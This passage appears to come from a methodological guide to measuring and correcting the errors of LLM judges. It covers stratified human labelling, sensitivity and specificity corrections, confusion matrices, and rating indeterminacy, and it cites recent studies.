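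Reading the disagreements can also reveal that the judge and the person define a category differently. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a person checked 521 fields of bibliographic references. The judge labeled 265 of them partial matches, and the person labeled 312. Much of the gap arose because the person counted related publication types as partial matches, while the judge treated every difference in type as a mismatch. A clearer definition of a partial match could resolve that disagreement, but more labels would not.

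Human labels contain mistakes too. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author labeled parts of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on 12 of 30 in one round. On review, five of the disagreements were the author's errors, three were clear errors by the judge and four were borderline. It is therefore worth having a second person label at least some of the sample.

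### How many answers to label

The uncertainty in the weighted estimate depends on how many answers people label in each category. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of this kind of estimate. For pass-or-fail labels, the standard error is approximately:

√ sum over categories of [w² × (1 − n/N) × h(1 − h) / n]

Here w is the category's share of all answers, N is the number of answers in it, n is the number labeled and h is the human pass rate. The term h(1 − h) is largest when people pass half the category and small when they pass nearly all or nearly none. In the example, it is 0.23 for "mostly meets", 0.05 for "meets" and 0.04 for "fail".

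The table shows the effect of labeling more "mostly meets" answers, with 100 labels for "meets" and 50 for "fail" throughout.

| "Mostly meets" answers labeled | 95% margin of error in points | Share of variance from "mostly meets" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.0 | 89% |
| 25 | ±4.7 | 75% |
| 50 | ±3.6 | 57% |
| 100 | ±2.8 | 32% |
| All 230 | ±2.3 | 0% |

With only ten labels in the middle category, labeling all 770 of the other answers would still leave a margin of more than six points.

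An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels also has to decide how to divide them between categories. Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every group received the same number and 2.46 points when labels were divided in proportion to group size. Those groups differed greatly in size. The categories in the 1,000-answer example are more even, so the choice matters less. With 200 labels, the margin is 3.6 points for proportional samples, 3.5 for equal samples and 3.3 for the best possible split. A random sample of 200 that ignored the verdicts would have a margin of 6.1 points, so grouping answers by verdict before sampling is useful even though the verdicts are unreliable as grades.

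Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional samples. In their main tests, after they sorted answers into ten groups by score, also using the scores to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Uneven samples sometimes helped more, but they made the estimate worse when answers with confident scores turned out to vary in quality. An evaluator who assumes that "meets" is reliable and labels only a few of those answers runs the same risk.

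### Correcting for the judge's errors

The weighted estimate needs fresh human labels for each system. An alternative is to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct later pass rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

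The formula uses two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's expected pass rate p consists of correct passes and false passes:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the human pass rates imply about 584 acceptable answers and 416 unacceptable ones. The lenient rule passes 98.3% of the acceptable answers and fails 57.8% of the unacceptable ones, so its 75% pass rate is corrected to (0.75 + 0.578 − 1) / (0.578 + 0.983 − 1), or 58.5%. The strict rule passes 84.5% of the acceptable answers and fails 93.7% of the unacceptable ones, and its 52% pass rate is also corrected to 58.5%. Both corrected rates match the weighted estimate because all three use the same labels.

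The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.78 for the strict rule and 0.56 for the lenient one. A one-point error in the reported rate therefore becomes an error of 1.3 points under the strict rule and 1.8 points under the lenient one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. A loophole category lowers specificity, so it also makes the corrected rate less precise.

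Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from 10% of the human-labeled pairs. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

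### Correcting several categories at once

If people use the same categories as the judge, the evaluator can correct the share of answers in each one. The error rates then form a confusion matrix, M. Each entry is the probability that the judge gives a particular verdict when people would give a particular verdict. If v lists the judge's category shares and t lists the shares people would give, then:

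v = Mt, so t = M⁻¹v

Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated items with six verdicts, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a judge that overused the middle of the scale. They report how many items fell in each category, and adding up these counts gives the pass rate under two pass rules.

| Pass rule | True rate | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak accept" passes | 50.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
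| "Weak accept" fails | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.2% |

The correction removes a five-point error when "weak accept" counts as a fail, but it doesn't help when "weak accept" counts as a pass, because the judge's errors on the two sides of the pass line had already nearly canceled out. The corrected counts also vary more. The standard error for the number of "weak accept" items rose from 2.4 to 11.8 because the researchers had to estimate the matrix from 200 labels. A six-category matrix has 30 error rates to estimate, while a three-category matrix has six. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories when labels are scarce.

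A confusion matrix can show that a judge uses "mostly meets" too often, but not whether answers with that label should pass. If the evaluator only needs a pass rate, asking people for a pass or a fail is simpler and resolves both questions.

### When the share of good answers changes

Evaluators often want to reuse old labels for a new system, but each method's estimate then relies on something having stayed the same since the labels were collected. Suppose the system in the example improves until 80% of its answers deserve to pass, while the judge treats acceptable and unacceptable answers as before. The judge would then return about 69% "meets", 18% "mostly meets" and 13% "fail". The table shows what each method would report using the old labels, with the lenient pass rule where one is needed.

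| Method | What it assumes | Estimate (true rate 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | The judge's rate equals the true rate | 87.1% |
| Old human labels alone | The share of good answers hasn't changed | 58.5% |
| Judge's rate minus its old excess over people | The excess hasn't changed | 70.5% |
| Weighted estimate with old human pass rates | The human pass rate in each category hasn't changed | 72.3% |
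| Sensitivity and specificity correction | The judge's error rates on good and bad answers haven't changed | 80.0% |

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the share of good answers differed between the labeled data and the new data. Only the correction based on sensitivity and specificity remained unbiased.

The weighted estimate is too low because a better system has a higher share of good answers in every category. People would now pass about 60% of the "mostly meets" answers instead of 35%. With the same judge and definition, a category can therefore let through mostly unacceptable answers from a weak system but mostly acceptable ones from a stronger system.

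The correction works in this example only because the judge's error rates stayed the same, but they can change between versions of a system. The next version of the system described earlier received 520 "meets", 310 "mostly meets" and 170 "fail". With the old error rates, the lenient pass rate corrects to 73% and the strict rate to 58%. If those error rates still held, the two results would be about equal. The new version's bad answers may be closer to acceptable, so the judge gives more of them "mostly meets". An evaluator can compare the two corrected rates without collecting more data, and a gap this large means new labels are needed. When error rates depend on something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and averaging the results.

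When evaluating a single system, it is often better to use human labels to grade its answers directly than to correct a judge. Choi, Kuai and colleagues found that correction needed fewer labels than having people grade a random sample of answers for only 6 of 56 pairs of system and judge on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as grading the answers directly. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges beat direct human grading on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Correction makes more sense when the same labels can be used for many systems and the judge's error rates are stable.

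### When more than one verdict is reasonable

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people can reasonably disagree about an answer when the criterion has more than one sensible reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). They argue that forcing raters to choose one verdict hides it, because a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, and people and models may pick differently.

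The researchers had nine commercial LLMs judge items in 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or a text is toxic. Each judge rated the items both by choosing one option and by choosing every reasonable option. The researchers then estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. Two judges that accept similar options for a summary could therefore give different verdicts when forced to choose one.

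Evaluators often choose the judge that agrees most with people's forced choices. In these experiments, judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse at the actual task than judges chosen using all the options people considered reasonable. In one fluency test, a standard agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. Collecting both forced choices and all reasonable options for 100 items was enough to avoid most of the loss in performance.

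The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other options people would have accepted, using the range they had found in the models. The study therefore shows that forced choices can mislead under plausible conditions, but not how often they do.

Indeterminacy also means that the 35% human pass rate for "mostly meets" could describe two different situations. People might all agree on which 35% of those answers pass, or every answer might be borderline, with 35% of people passing it. Distinguishing these cases requires at least two labels per answer. Two labelers would always agree in the first case, but only about 55% of the time in the second (0.35² + 0.65²). A better definition could split the category in the first case, whereas in the second the evaluator has to decide what the criterion means.

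Labelers can also mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Suppose that of the 230 "mostly meets" answers, 50 could only pass, 130 could only fail and 50 could either pass or fail. If the other human pass rates stay the same, the overall pass rate is 55% when those last 50 answers fail and 60% when they pass. More labels would not narrow this range, because those 50 answers have no single correct verdict until the evaluator settles the standard. Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing instructions that resolve such cases where possible, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe". That verdict should be separate from "partly satisfied".

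### Agreement between judges is not enough

Evaluators sometimes use a panel of LLM judges instead of people, and take disagreement among the judges to mean that the rubric is unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether fixing the unclear parts brings the judges' grades closer to people's. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogue. For each rubric, a language model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses.

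On the summaries, agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, barely changed (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

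These results show that judges can converge without any detectable gain in accuracy. The likely reason is that a vague clause has several readings, and a model that rewrites it without human labels may choose one the human experts did not intend. Clearer rubrics could still slightly raise or lower agreement with humans, since Han and Kim did not test for equivalence.

A trial run before the main experiment shows that judges can agree on a wrong verdict. One medical criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, although Claude's explanation said it should fail. If several judges make the same mistake with "mostly meets", their agreement will make the category look reliable even though it lets them pass responses that should fail. Han and Kim suggest using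 disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.
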